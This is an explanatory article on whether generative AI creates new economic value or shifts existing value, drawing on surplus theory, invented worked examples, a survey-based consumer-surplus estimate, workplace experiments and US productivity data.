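# Does generative AI create new economic value or redistribute existing value?

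## What it means to create, transfer or capture value

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, computer code, sound or video on request. Since OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, these tools have drawn users and income away from older businesses, including homework services, question-and-answer sites and publishers. Their losses are not necessarily losses to the economy as a whole, because a student who stops paying a tutoring company either keeps the money or pays it to an AI company. Arguments about AI's economic worth often confuse two questions that economists treat separately. One is whether using AI creates value that nobody had before. The other is who ends up with the value, however much there is.

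### Language models and what they cost

Most of the products in dispute run on a large language model, a program that predicts how a piece of text continues. It works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide written for Congress, gives the example of "unbelievable", which a model may split into "un", "believe" and "able". *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes how the model produces longer answers by sampling one token at a time, each based on the user's input and everything it has generated so far.

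A provider, meaning a company that develops AI models or sells access to them, faces two main costs, training and inference. To train a model, the developer runs huge amounts of text through it and adjusts its parameters, the learned numbers inside it, until its predictions improve. Training costs the same however many customers the model later attracts. Inference, or running the trained model to produce output, adds a cost with each use. More tokens require more computing, and AI firms often charge by the token, as the USCC notes.

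Some developers publish their models' parameters. China's DeepSeek V4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are examples of these open-weight models. Any firm with the hardware can download one, run it and sell the output, sometimes in competition with the developer. Other developers keep the parameters private and sell access only through their own apps and interfaces.

### Surplus, transfer and capture

Consumer surplus is what a good is worth to its users in money, minus what they pay for it. Producer surplus is what sellers receive for a good, minus what it costs them to supply it. Total surplus is the sum of the two; textbooks such as OpenStax's *Demand, Supply, and Efficiency* also call it social surplus. If a good is worth v to its buyer, sells at price p and costs c to supply, then

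consumer surplus + producer surplus = (v − p) + (p − c) = v − c.

The price sets how the buyer and the seller divide the surplus, and it affects the size of the surplus only by determining who buys.

A product creates value when it raises total surplus. A transfer leaves total surplus unchanged because one party's gain equals another's loss, as when a seller gives a discount to someone who would have bought anyway. Value capture is the share of the value a product creates that its seller keeps as profit.

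All of these comparisons need a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened without the AI tool. If the user would otherwise have gone to another service or worker, economists call the use substitution. If the user would otherwise have bought or done nothing of the kind, the use is market expansion. With market expansion, all of v − c is new value, while substitution creates value only to the extent that the AI tool is better or cheaper to supply than what it replaces.

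### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a student named Ruth pays a company $20 for homework help. The help is worth $30 to her and costs the company $5 to supply. Ruth's surplus is $10, the company's is $15, and total surplus is $25.

Then a free chatbot appears that is worth $32 to Ruth and costs its provider $2 to run. Ruth switches, and her surplus rises from $10 to $32, a gain of $22. The homework company loses its $15 and the AI provider loses $2. Total surplus rises from $25 to $30.

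So $17 of Ruth's $22 is a transfer, most of it from the homework company and a little from the AI provider's investors. The other $5 is new value: $2 because Ruth prefers the chatbot, and $3 because it costs less to supply.

Another student, Omar, never paid for homework help. The chatbot is worth $12 to him. Nobody loses a sale when he starts using it, so his use adds $10 of new value after the $2 running cost. That is twice as much new value as Ruth's use adds, although he values the tool far less than she does.

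The provider might later start to charge. The table supposes that the homework company does not respond by cutting its own price.

| Situation | Students' surplus | Homework company | AI provider | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth pays $20 for human help | $10 | $15 | $0 | $25 |
| Ruth uses a free chatbot | $32 | $0 | −$2 | $30 |
| Ruth and Omar use a free chatbot | $44 | $0 | −$4 | $40 |
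| The chatbot costs $10 | $24 | $0 | $16 | $40 |
| The chatbot costs $20 | $12 | $0 | $18 | $30 |

At a price of $10, the provider makes a profit of $16 instead of a loss, and total surplus stays at $40. At $20, the provider earns slightly more, but Omar stops using the chatbot and the $10 of value from his use is lost. Value created and value captured are therefore separate quantities, but trying to capture more can reduce the amount created.

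Consumer surplus and total surplus can move in opposite directions. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) models a platform where human creators' work competes with AI-generated content. In the model, paying creators for training data raises the price of their work, and some customers switch to the AI content, which the platform prices at the most those customers would pay. Consumer surplus falls, but total surplus rises.

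### Why revenue, profit and GDP are poor measures

Now that Ruth and Omar both use the free chatbot, spending on homework help has fallen from $20 to zero, and combined profit has gone from $15 to a loss of $4. Yet total surplus has risen by $15, so anyone who judged the chatbot only by sales or profits would wrongly conclude that it had destroyed value.

Revenue can also overstate the value created. Suppose the chatbot were worth as much to Ruth as the human help, cost as much to supply and sold at the same $20. The AI provider would book $20 of revenue and $15 of profit, but total surplus would not change.

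Gross domestic product (GDP) has a similar problem because it values what a country produces in a year at market prices. A free chatbot adds almost nothing to it directly. GDP falls by $20 when Ruth stops paying for help, unless she spends the money on something else. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) notes that most consumers pay little or nothing for real generative AI products, so market transactions reflect only a small part of their value to users. GDP can also rise when people are worse off. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's web page on the same research, *What is generative AI worth?*, gives the example of accidents and natural disasters, after which spending on repairs and clean-up counts as output.

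Consumer surplus alone is also an incomplete measure of value created. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their study as "not a full welfare analysis" because it leaves out producer surplus and any side effects on third parties. In the invented example, such an estimate would include Ruth's $22 gain but not the homework company's $15 loss.

One limitation of total surplus is that it gives a dollar the same weight whoever gains or loses it. It can therefore rise even when many people would call the result unjust, particularly if the losers are freelancers of modest means and nobody compensates them. *Justifying Redistributive Regulations* (Lienke, 2023) describes the traditional defence of equal weighting in American cost-benefit analysis, which is that regulators should maximise total surplus and Congress can correct unfair distribution through taxes and transfers. The paper partly challenges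 that division of labour. The British Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, *The Green Book* (2026), includes distributional effects in its definition of social value.

### When a competitor's lost sales are a loss to society

The homework company's loss of $15 matters to its owners and staff, but Ruth gains the same $15, so the two amounts cancel out. That leaves the $5 of resources, mostly a tutor's time, that the company no longer uses. Counting this $5 as a saving assumes that the tutor finds other work worth $5. If the tutor finds none and gets no benefit from the free time, the switch yields no saving in human labour and creates no value. Textbook examples usually assume that displaced workers find new jobs, but a specialised worker in a shrinking trade may take years to find one.

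Even with full re-employment, a lost sale can mean the loss of a benefit that neither buyer nor seller had priced, such as learning in the case of homework help. Ruth values the chatbot at $32 on the evening she uses it. If a tutor would have taught her algebra and the chatbot only gives her the answers, that figure may leave out most of what she loses. But a chatbot can also teach, so the direction of the effect is uncertain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list the loss or gain of expertise among the effects outside their estimate.

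Some displaced services also produce public goods, which many people can use without using them up and which are hard to charge for. An answer on an open forum helps everyone who later searches for it, while the same answer in a private chat helps one person. *The Paradox of Reuse in 2026* (2026) describes a worry from 2015 that Google could weaken Wikipedia by showing its content directly in search results, because visits to Wikipedia bring in volunteers and donations. AI raises the same possibility on a larger scale. In a theoretical model by Krasowski (2026), better AI draws readers away from websites and weakens the incentive to publish, but it also lowers the cost of producing content and brings scattered knowledge together.

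Wasted effort is the remaining way in which lost sales can signal a social loss, and the standard treatment is forty years old. Business stealing is the part of a firm's sales that comes from rivals' customers and not from new demand. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, asked whether a market that anyone may enter ends up with the right number of firms. In their model each firm pays a fixed set-up cost to enter, and the firms then compete, though not so fiercely that price falls to the cost of producing one more unit (the marginal cost). When one more firm joins N existing ones that sell identical products, total surplus changes by

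entrant's profit + N × (price − marginal cost) × (change in each existing firm's output).

If rivals sell less after the entry, the last factor is negative, and the entrant's profit overstates what society gains. The entrant's income includes sales it took from rivals. For society, those sales only moved from one firm to another, and the move required another set-up cost.

The invented market shows how this can happen. Suppose the chatbot costs $8 to train and sells for $10. A single provider serves both students and earns $16 before training costs, or $8 after them. Total surplus after training costs is $32, which is $7 more than before the chatbot existed. Now a rival trains an identical model for another $8 and takes one of the two students, while the price stays at $10. Each provider breaks even, and the students are no better off than they were with one provider. Total surplus falls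 to $24, which is $1 less than before the chatbot existed.

Mankiw and Whinston found that this bias can be large. In one version of their model, with a straight-line demand curve and firms that each choose how much to produce, seven firms enter where three would be best, and 26 enter where eight would be best. The loss to society is modest by comparison, at 7.8% of the largest surplus the market could yield before set-up costs when seven firms enter, and 3.8% when 26 do. The loss can be much larger if the firms act as a cartel and keep the price at the monopoly level, because new firms then keep entering until set-up costs use up all the profit.

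These results depend on conditions that may not hold for AI. If competition drives price down to marginal cost, the bias disappears (ignoring the fact that firms come in whole numbers), because a firm that loses a sale to a rival no longer loses any margin. If products differ, each entrant adds variety that customers value but that the entrant cannot fully charge for, so a market can have too few firms. In *Free entry versus socially optimal entry*, Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras (2014) extended the theory to industries with some economies of scale and confirmed that there are too many firms when entrants take business from rivals and too few when entry increases rivals' business. These effects are harder to measure, and Berry and Waldfogel made one of the first attempts in *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting*, using data on stations, listeners and advertising prices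 in 135 American metropolitan markets.

### The sceptical argument and the opposing case

With these terms, the case against AI's economic value can take the form of four premises and a conclusion.

1. People mostly use AI in place of services and workers they would otherwise have used.
2. What users gain from the switch, the producers of the older services lose.
3. Providers compete for a fixed set of capabilities, so that one provider's success comes at another's expense.
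4. Models with the same capabilities are interchangeable, and sellers of interchangeable goods earn no margin.

Therefore AI adds little value, and the people who have invested in it will lose their money.

In late 2024, The Economist's *What ChatGPT's corporate victims have in common* cited the homework service Chegg, the programmers' forum Stack Overflow and the translation company RWS as businesses harmed by ChatGPT, though it noted that Chegg and RWS had other troubles too. In the blog post *Gen AI snake eating its own tail* (2026), a software author who uses AI regularly and credits it with large productivity gains argues that the models extract value from human-made content and that AI companies and their users keep all of it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that people who use several AI tools do not value access significantly more than people who use one, which may hint that the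 average user sees the tools as close substitutes.

Those who think AI creates a great deal of value dispute each step. They reply that much AI use resembles Omar's, answering questions nobody would have paid a professional to answer and writing small programs nobody would have commissioned. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) cites a company figure that Google was processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, seven times as many as a year earlier. Token counts are weak evidence of value, since a longer answer to the same question uses more tokens, but growth this large is hard to explain if AI is only replacing older services one for one.

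Defenders of AI say that where it does replace something, it is often so much cheaper or better that users gain more than producers lose. They cite the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's survey-based estimate of a consumer surplus of $183 billion a year in the United States by July 2026. They also cite national productivity figures. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist Alex Imas (2026) at first found no trace of AI in those figures, but reported in March 2026 that newly revised data showed signs of it, and warned that this was not the final word. Erik Brynjolfsson goes further, arguing that the American economy is moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase". The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* points out that he also co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI.

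On competition, defenders answer that providers keep adding capabilities, each of which can make new uses possible. If competition then pushes prices down towards the cost of inference, users gain the margin that investors would otherwise have earned.

This last reply reveals a gap in the sceptical argument, which uses different premises to support the two halves of its conclusion. The claims that AI replaces existing services and that users' gains match producers' losses are about creation. If both are true, AI adds little. The claims about a fixed prize and vanishing margins are about capture, and both can be true even if AI creates a great deal of value. Suppose competition among identical chatbots drives the price in the invented market down to the $2 that each costs to run. The providers earn nothing, Ruth's surplus is $30, Omar's is $10, and the total is the same $40 as when the chatbot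 was free. Losses for investors would therefore not show that AI is worth little to the world. Large profits would not show that it is worth much either, because a provider can profit by taking customers from someone else.

How value is captured does affect how much is created, in two ways. First, rival providers may each pay to train much the same model, which is the waste that Mankiw and Whinston describe. Second, a price of $2 covers inference but none of the $8 training cost. A provider that expected that price would not train the model, and Ruth and Omar would go without a chatbot that was worth building.

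## What users say AI is worth to them

The example of Ruth and Omar assumed how much the chatbot was worth to each of them. Economists have to find out what AI is worth to real users, and one way is to ask them. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues offered Americans a hypothetical sum of money to go without AI for a month.

### How the survey works

The team recruited adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Quotas matched the sample to the American population by age, gender and ethnicity, and the survey ended early for anyone who had never used generative AI. The first wave produced 1,491 usable responses in July 2025, and the second produced 1,908 in March 2026.

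Each respondent received a single offer of money to give up all AI tools for a month, starting the next morning. The amount was chosen at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500, and the respondent answered yes or no. The share of people who refused a given amount shows the share of users who value a month of AI at more than that amount.

The question measures willingness to accept, the smallest payment for which a person would give up something they now have. A subscriber's answer is already net of the fee. Someone who gets $50 of benefit a month from a $20 subscription would save $20 by giving it up, so they would need only another $30 to be as well off as before. That $30 is their consumer surplus.

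Economists can also ask about willingness to pay, the most a person would spend to get something. Brynjolfsson and colleagues preferred willingness to accept because users already have AI. The choice may matter a great deal. *Valuing Facebook* (Sunstein, 2019) reported that people in a national survey wanted far more money to give up social media than they would pay to have it. One of Sunstein's explanations is that people spend time on social media that they don't value much on reflection. Another is that some gave low answers to protest the idea of paying. If the first explanation also holds for some uses of AI, willingness to accept overstates the benefit.

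### From yes-or-no answers to $172 billion

Brynjolfsson and colleagues fitted a logit curve, a standard tool for analysing yes-or-no choices, to the answers:

probability of accepting p dollars = Λ(α + β ln p), where Λ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The team estimated α and β from the data. A larger β means that acceptance rises faster as the offer grows. Half of users accept when α + β ln p equals zero, so

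median = e^(−α/β).

The mean is the area under the curve of refusals, up to the largest offer:

mean = ∫ from 0 to 500 of [1 − Λ(α + β ln p)] dp.

The area gives the mean because a user who values AI at $40 refuses every offer below $40, and so adds $40 to the sum over all users.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean value per user per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
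| Users aged 18–64 | 98.78 million | 115.33 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The last row is the mean times the number of users times twelve months:

$98 × 98.78 million × 12 = $116 billion

$124.50 × 115.33 million × 12 = $172 billion.

The user counts come from a separate survey, which found that the share of adults using generative AI rose from 48% to 56%. The counts exclude people aged 65 and over, so the totals are somewhat too low.

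Of the $56 billion increase, about $31 billion comes from a higher value per existing user and $19 billion from new users, counted at the old value per user. The remaining $5 billion or so comes from counting those new users at the higher value. In the latest wave, from July 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the total at $183 billion, 58% more than a year earlier. Value per user had fallen slightly since March, so the growth since then came from additional users, at least seven million if the total is right.

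An earlier survey shows where such a mean comes from without any curve-fitting. Collis, in *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, lists the share of users who preferred to keep AI at each offer at the end of 2024:

| Offer | $1 | $3 | $7 | $20 | $55 | $150 | $400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who kept AI | 55.9% | 50.6% | 46.5% | 42.1% | 28.4% | 27.5% | 12.2% |

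Joining these points with straight lines and measuring the area underneath gives about $98, the mean that Collis reports. Half of that area lies between $150 and $400. With 82.3 million users, the total for 2024 was $97 billion. This 2024 figure is uncertain because the median in a smaller survey of 502 people that December was only $0.52, while half of Collis's respondents turned down $3.

### The average user and the typical user

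Using the March 2026 median instead of the mean lowers the total from $172 billion to about $16 billion ($11.48 × 115.33 million × 12). The mean is much higher because a minority of users place a very high value on AI. Suppose three people value it at $1, $11 and $360 a month. The total is $372, which is three times the mean of $124, but multiplying the median by three gives only $33. The mean is therefore the right figure for estimating aggregate surplus.

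The median is a better measure of what AI does for most people. In *One More Reason Americans Hate AI* (September 2026), the economist Paul Krugman argued that the technology does nothing for ordinary Americans. The economics writer Noah Smith replied in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* (2026) that Krugman had basically ignored the benefits to consumers, among others. The survey partly supports both. The $172 billion total is hard to reconcile with Krugman's claim, but half of users would give up AI for a month for less than the price of a cheap lunch. The fitted curve implies that about 27% of users would do so for a dollar. Together with people who don't use AI at all, they make up roughly three in five working-age adults.

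The mean has its own weakness because it depends on the $500 cut-off. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that 12% of respondents refused even that offer. Counted at exactly $500 each, these people contribute $60 of the $124.50 mean, or nearly half. If the random draw spread the offers evenly, about 270 people saw the $500 offer and only about 33 refused it.

The authors call the cut-off conservative, since some of those people may value AI at far more than $500. That is true, but the fitted curve cannot show how much more. The published mean and median imply a β of about 0.41, and whenever β is below 1 the area under this kind of curve grows without limit as the cut-off rises. The same curve gives very different totals for different cut-offs:

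| Cut-off | Mean value per month | Consumer surplus per year |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | about $64 | about $89 billion |
| $500 | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| $1,000 | about $201 | about $279 billion |

The curve may also overstate how many users would refuse large offers. It implies that between 17% and 18% would refuse $500, but only 12% did. The $172 billion is therefore best read as roughly the right size for the stated cut-off, and it could be too high or too low by tens of billions of dollars.

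### Stated values and actual behaviour

Nobody in the AI survey had to stop using AI or received the money. People often answer hypothetical questions differently from real ones, and for Facebook their hypothetical answers were too low. Collis reports that values from experiments with real consequences were 3.5 times the hypothetical ones. Perhaps people readily agree to a month without a service when nobody will enforce it. It is not known whether they also understate the value of AI.

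Researchers could use real payments to measure what AI is worth to users. *How much is social media worth?* describes auctions in which Facebook users bid the amount they would need to be paid to stop using it. The winner's payment depended on someone else's bid, so nobody could gain by exaggerating. In a similar auction for AI, it would be harder to make sure that winners stopped using it, because chatbots are now built into search engines and office software.

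People who answer online surveys may also be keener on technology than most, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge. They reduce this problem by taking the number of users from outside data, but that doesn't correct the mix of heavy and light users in the sample. The mix affects the results because frequency of use is the strongest predictor of the value users report. Regular users' median is $36.90 a month higher than infrequent users'. In the March 2026 sample, 44% said they used AI regularly.

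Payment records suggest that the sample may lean towards enthusiasts. About a quarter of respondents said they had a paid subscription, which would be 14% of all working-age adults if the sample represented AI users well. In *Competition in Generative AI*, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) used card transactions from 174 million American consumers and found that only 2.9% were paying for a major AI service in April 2026. The figures are not fully comparable, because the survey covered any AI tool and included subscriptions paid for by employers, while the card data cover only four providers' consumer plans. Still, these differences seem unlikely to explain all of a fivefold gap.

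The card data are compatible with the high valuations. Egan and colleagues found that nearly all subscribers pay $30 a month or less, but a person who values AI at $500 has no reason to pay more than the going price. If someone uses only free versions, we can infer that the paid version is not worth its extra cost to them, but not how much they would miss AI altogether.

How people spend their time is stronger evidence that the gain is real. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2025), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, examined browsing on home computers in more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. People who adopt ChatGPT may differ from those who do not, or may start using it when they begin a task such as a job search. The researchers therefore measured the share of each household's browsing before ChatGPT's release that was on sites whose functions a chatbot could perform.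 Households with a higher share were more likely to adopt ChatGPT later, and the researchers used that difference to estimate ChatGPT's effects.

The study found that adopting generative AI reduced time on productive sites, such as education and job-hunting sites, and increased time on leisure sites. People mostly used ChatGPT alongside productive browsing, so the most likely explanation is that it helped them finish chores faster. The method assumes that more exposed households would otherwise have changed their habits in the same way as less exposed ones, and it does not put a dollar value on the extra leisure. But it does not rely on answers to hypothetical questions, and its findings are consistent with the survey's.

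### Who receives the value, and what the revenue comparison leaves out

Nearly half of respondents (48.6%) use AI in their jobs, and work use adds about $9 a month to the median valuation. This complicates the claim that consumers receive the benefit. An employee who finishes a report early and goes home gains personally, and the survey should capture that gain. If the employer instead assigns another report, most of the gain may go to the firm or its customers, and the employee's valuation won't include that share. An employee might also demand a large payment to give up AI only because they fear falling behind at work.

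Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compare their estimate with providers' revenue. They put the worldwide revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft from consumer AI products at $14.2 billion in 2025, citing a forecast by the research firm Gartner. American users' surplus of $172 billion is about twelve times as much, which they consider consistent with earlier evidence that innovators keep only a small share of the gains from new technology.

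The comparison covers only consumer sales and excludes what businesses pay, although the survey includes the value people get from using AI at work, sometimes on an employer's subscription. Collis compares $97 billion of surplus with roughly $7 billion of American revenue and calculates that consumers received about 93% of the gains in 2024. Subtracting providers' costs from that revenue would raise the consumers' share. A lower cut-off or a less enthusiastic sample would reduce it, though users would probably still gain much more than providers' consumer businesses.

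Users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude reported values that did not differ significantly, but the surplus cannot be attributed to any one provider because the question was about losing every AI tool at once. A ChatGPT user who would want $100 to give up all AI tools might want only $2 to switch to Gemini. The questionnaire's wording is slightly ambiguous because it uses "any AI tool", where the paper's main text has "all AI tools". Respondents who thought they would lose only one tool would have given values that were too low.

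### Adding free goods to GDP

The survey belongs to a larger project called GDP-B, in which the B stands for benefits. The aim is to supplement GDP with the value that people get from free and new goods. In its simplest form, the measure for a given year is

market output + (value per unit of the free good × quantity used).

The second term is zero before the good exists. Growth in GDP-B is the inflation-adjusted growth of the whole sum. *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023) estimated that counting Facebook would add 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to American welfare growth, and counting improvements in smartphones about 0.63 points. For AI, the $56 billion increase between July 2025 and March 2026 is about 0.2% of a roughly $30 trillion economy.

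GDP-B measures net value creation more closely than consumer surplus does, because its first term, GDP, falls when AI displaces sales. When Ruth switches to the free chatbot, GDP loses her $20 payment. Suppose the tutor uses the freed time to produce $5 of something else, and the chatbot uses $2 of computing that would otherwise have produced $2 of other output. Market output then falls by $17 ($20 − $5 + $2). Adding Ruth's gain of $22 leaves an increase of $5, which matches the rise in total surplus. The $172 billion figure includes only gains like Ruth's $22.

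### From users' gain to net creation

The survey can misstate even what users have gained from AI, because respondents compare AI with the alternatives they have today, which AI has already changed. Before the chatbot, Ruth had a surplus of $10 from the homework company. If the company is still there at the same price, she would want $22 to give up a chatbot worth $32 to her, and $22 is also her gain since before AI. If the company has closed and left her with no alternative, she would want the full $32, so the survey would record a bigger benefit even though Ruth was no better off.

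The amount users ask for to give up AI can also understate what they have gained from it. Suppose the homework company survives by cutting its price from $20 to $8. Ruth could now get a surplus of $22 from human help, so she would want only $10 to give up the chatbot. She is still $22 better off than before AI, partly because the chatbot forced the price down.

Some of the value that people report also depends on what other people do. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, measured how much parents would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their teenager. Each parent stated a maximum price, which the researchers compared with a random sum of money. If the parent's price was higher, the family got the subscription, and otherwise it got the money. This gave parents a reason to answer truthfully.

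In the first experiment, with 993 American parents, willingness to pay rose by more than 60% as the share of other teenagers using AI went from 20% to 80%. Yet 44% of parents said they would prefer a world where no students could use AI. Among parents who had read about a trial in which unrestricted AI use harmed students' mathematics, the figure was 57%, but these parents were willing to pay about as much as the others. Follow-up experiments found little sign that parents took other families' use as evidence of quality, so fear of falling behind is the more likely motive. Such a parent might refuse $50 to have AI taken away from their own child but welcome its removal from every child, and the American survey would count the refusal as a benefit. Schoolwork is unusually competitive, so the result probably does not apply to uses such as asking a chatbot for a recipe.

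A net estimate would have to combine

users' gain since before AI + AI providers' profit − displaced producers' losses + effects on everyone else.

To estimate these terms for a whole country, researchers would need to know what users would have done without AI, given the prices and quality of the services that existed before it. They could ask users about particular recent uses and check the answers against browsing and payment records. They would also need the profit margins of the businesses that lost sales. Workers' losses depend on what they earn in their next jobs, and providers' profits depend on the costs of training and inference. The effects on everyone else, such as fewer public answers on open forums, would be the hardest to value in money.

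If users are about $172 billion a year better off than before AI, as the survey suggests, then AI has created value unless displaced producers and AI providers together lose at least that much, assuming effects on everyone else are small.

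## Whether time saved at work becomes extra output

The survey's $172 billion leaves out most of what users' employers and customers gain. If workers finish tasks faster, a country can in principle produce more with the same people, but whether it does depends on what happens to the time they save.

### From a faster task to a richer economy

Suppose an employee named Lena earns $40 an hour and writes ten reports in a 40-hour week. Her employer buys an AI tool for $20 a week, which is also what the tool costs to supply. It cuts the time for each report from four hours to 3.2, so ten reports now take 32 hours, leaving eight hours. The table shows the weekly gains and losses from four uses of those hours, assuming that an hour of free time is worth $15 to Lena, that any other job pays her what she produces there, and that new customers would pay at most $100 for an extra report.

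| What happens to the eight hours | Lena | Employer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena goes home early on full pay | +$120 | −$20 | +$100 |
| The employer cuts her hours and she finds no other work | −$200 | +$300 | +$100 |
| The employer cuts her hours and she finds other work at $30 an hour | −$80 | +$300 | +$220 |
| Lena writes 2.5 more reports for new customers | $0 | +$230 | +$230 |

Lena's free time creates $100 of value whether or not she is paid for it, but she gains if it is paid and loses $200 if it is unpaid. When the employer cuts her hours, it records a gain of $300 whether or not she finds other work. Part of that gain is a transfer from Lena, $80 if she finds other work and $200 if she doesn't.

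The extra reports add $230 only if the customers are new to the market. If the employer wins them from a rival, much of the gain is business that the rival loses.

Lena's employer can hold its prices and keep the savings as profit if it is the only firm with the tool. If its rivals have the tool too, competition pushes prices down, which passes the savings to customers and somewhat increases total sales.

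### What workplace experiments measure

Most workplace studies measure only the first step, which is whether AI speeds up a task. Imas summarises about twenty of them. The one usually cited is *Generative AI at Work* (2025), in which Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents while their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. They compared agents who had the assistant with those still waiting for it, and found that it raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 14–15%. The increase was 30–35% for less experienced agents. The most skilled agents gained little, and the quality of their work sometimes fell slightly.

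The number of support calls depends mainly on how many customers have problems, so faster agents lead to shorter queues, easier workdays or a smaller support department rather than 15% more solved problems. The study's 15% figure is the same in each case.

Software may be different, because most companies want more software than their programmers can write. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed three randomised trials with nearly 5,000 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers with an AI coding tool completed 26% more pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review. But the share of software builds that succeeded fell by about 5.5 percentage points, which Imas reads as a sign of more trial and error. Pull requests are also an intermediate product, and the trials did not measure the value of the extra code.

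Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring a market outcome. In seven field experiments in online retail between autumn 2023 and summer 2024, customer-service chatbots raised sales by 16% and AI-written product descriptions by about 2%. Some of the extra sales presumably came from shoppers who found things they would otherwise have missed, and some from shoppers who would have bought the same item from another shop. An experiment inside one business cannot separate the two.

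Workers' own estimates of the time they save are less reliable. In 2025, the research organisation METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks and chose at random whether they could use AI on each. They took 19% longer with AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. The sample was small and the tools were much weaker than those of late 2026, so the slowdown is a poor guide to AI's effect now, but the programmers' mistaken belief is harder to dismiss. Bick, Blandin and Deming used workers' own estimates from a 2024 national survey to calculate that generative AI saved about 1.4% of all American working hours. They also noted that workers might be taking the saved time as leisure.

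### What firms and payrolls show

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. Many workers used chatbots and reported saving time. Two years after ChatGPT's release, the records showed no effect on earnings or hours, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects above 2%. So neither workers nor employers had yet gained much from the time saved through changes in pay. The records do not cover output, and they end before AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, came into wide use.

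Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The survey ran between November 2025 and January 2026, and 69% of businesses were using AI, according to the American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. More than 80% of firms reported that AI had had no effect on their employment or productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three, executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and to reduce jobs by 0.7%. By these estimates, about half of the productivity gain would be extra output. The other half would come from producing the same output with fewer people, and its value to society depends on what those people do next.

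Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) report in *AI, Productivity, and Work* that American finance chiefs, by contrast, said AI helped mainly through new products and better ways of reaching customers, and less through cutting costs. The implied gains in revenue per worker in 2025 were about 0.8% in finance and high-skill services and 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services, well below the gains executives thought they had made. The researchers suggest that some output has yet to arrive. But even the measured gains may overstate what society gained, because a firm that uses AI to reach customers more effectively may be taking them from a competitor.

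### Is AI behind the rise in American productivity?

Business stealing cancels out in national figures, which is one reason to use them. American labour productivity, or output per hour worked, rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that it grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter alone. Together, these figures imply an annual rate of only about 1.6% over the previous three quarters.

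Erik Brynjolfsson bases his claim of a "harvest phase" on productivity growth of roughly 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade. He argues that firms first spend years reorganising and training around a new technology, which holds measured productivity down, and then benefit from it. Jason Furman, once President Obama's chief economist, was sceptical but now agrees that AI may be contributing to the growth.

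The Decoder objects that the growth Brynjolfsson cites may come from building AI infrastructure rather than from using AI. GDP includes spending on a data centre in the year it is built, whether or not anyone later benefits from it. In terms of total surplus, that spending is a cost, and AI has created value only once later benefits exceed it.

Economists try to separate the two effects with a standard breakdown. If we ignore changes in workers' skills,

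growth in output per hour ≈ growth in total factor productivity + capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour.

Total factor productivity (TFP) measures how efficiently an economy uses labour and capital together. Suppose capital's share of income is 40% and firms increase equipment per hour worked by 3%. Output per hour then rises by 1.2% with no gain in TFP, and much of the extra output pays for the equipment.

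In the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster show that output per hour has grown much faster than total factor productivity (TFP) in recent years. Their statistical model put the probability that the United States had entered a period of high productivity growth at 57% based on output per hour, but only 21% based on TFP. They are cautiously optimistic because the two measures also diverged in the mid-1990s, shortly before the gains from computers and the internet became clear.

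Philip Luck rejects that comparison in CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. Output accelerated in the late 1990s, but today it is growing at about its old pace while hours worked grow more slowly. He thinks companies kept too many workers in 2020 and 2021 and have since let them go or stopped replacing them. Growth in hours slowed most after 2022 in the industries that had held on to the most workers. None of six measures of exposure to AI predicted which industries cut hours or became more productive. This is strong evidence about the origin of the productivity rise, but it is weak evidence about 2026 because his industry data end in 2024.

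Productivity in the information sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI appeared, and much faster than in the economy as a whole, according to the FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). Programmers in the sector were early users of generative AI. But the sector also includes software companies, and *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI developers now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. Some of the improvement may therefore come from selling AI rather than using it.

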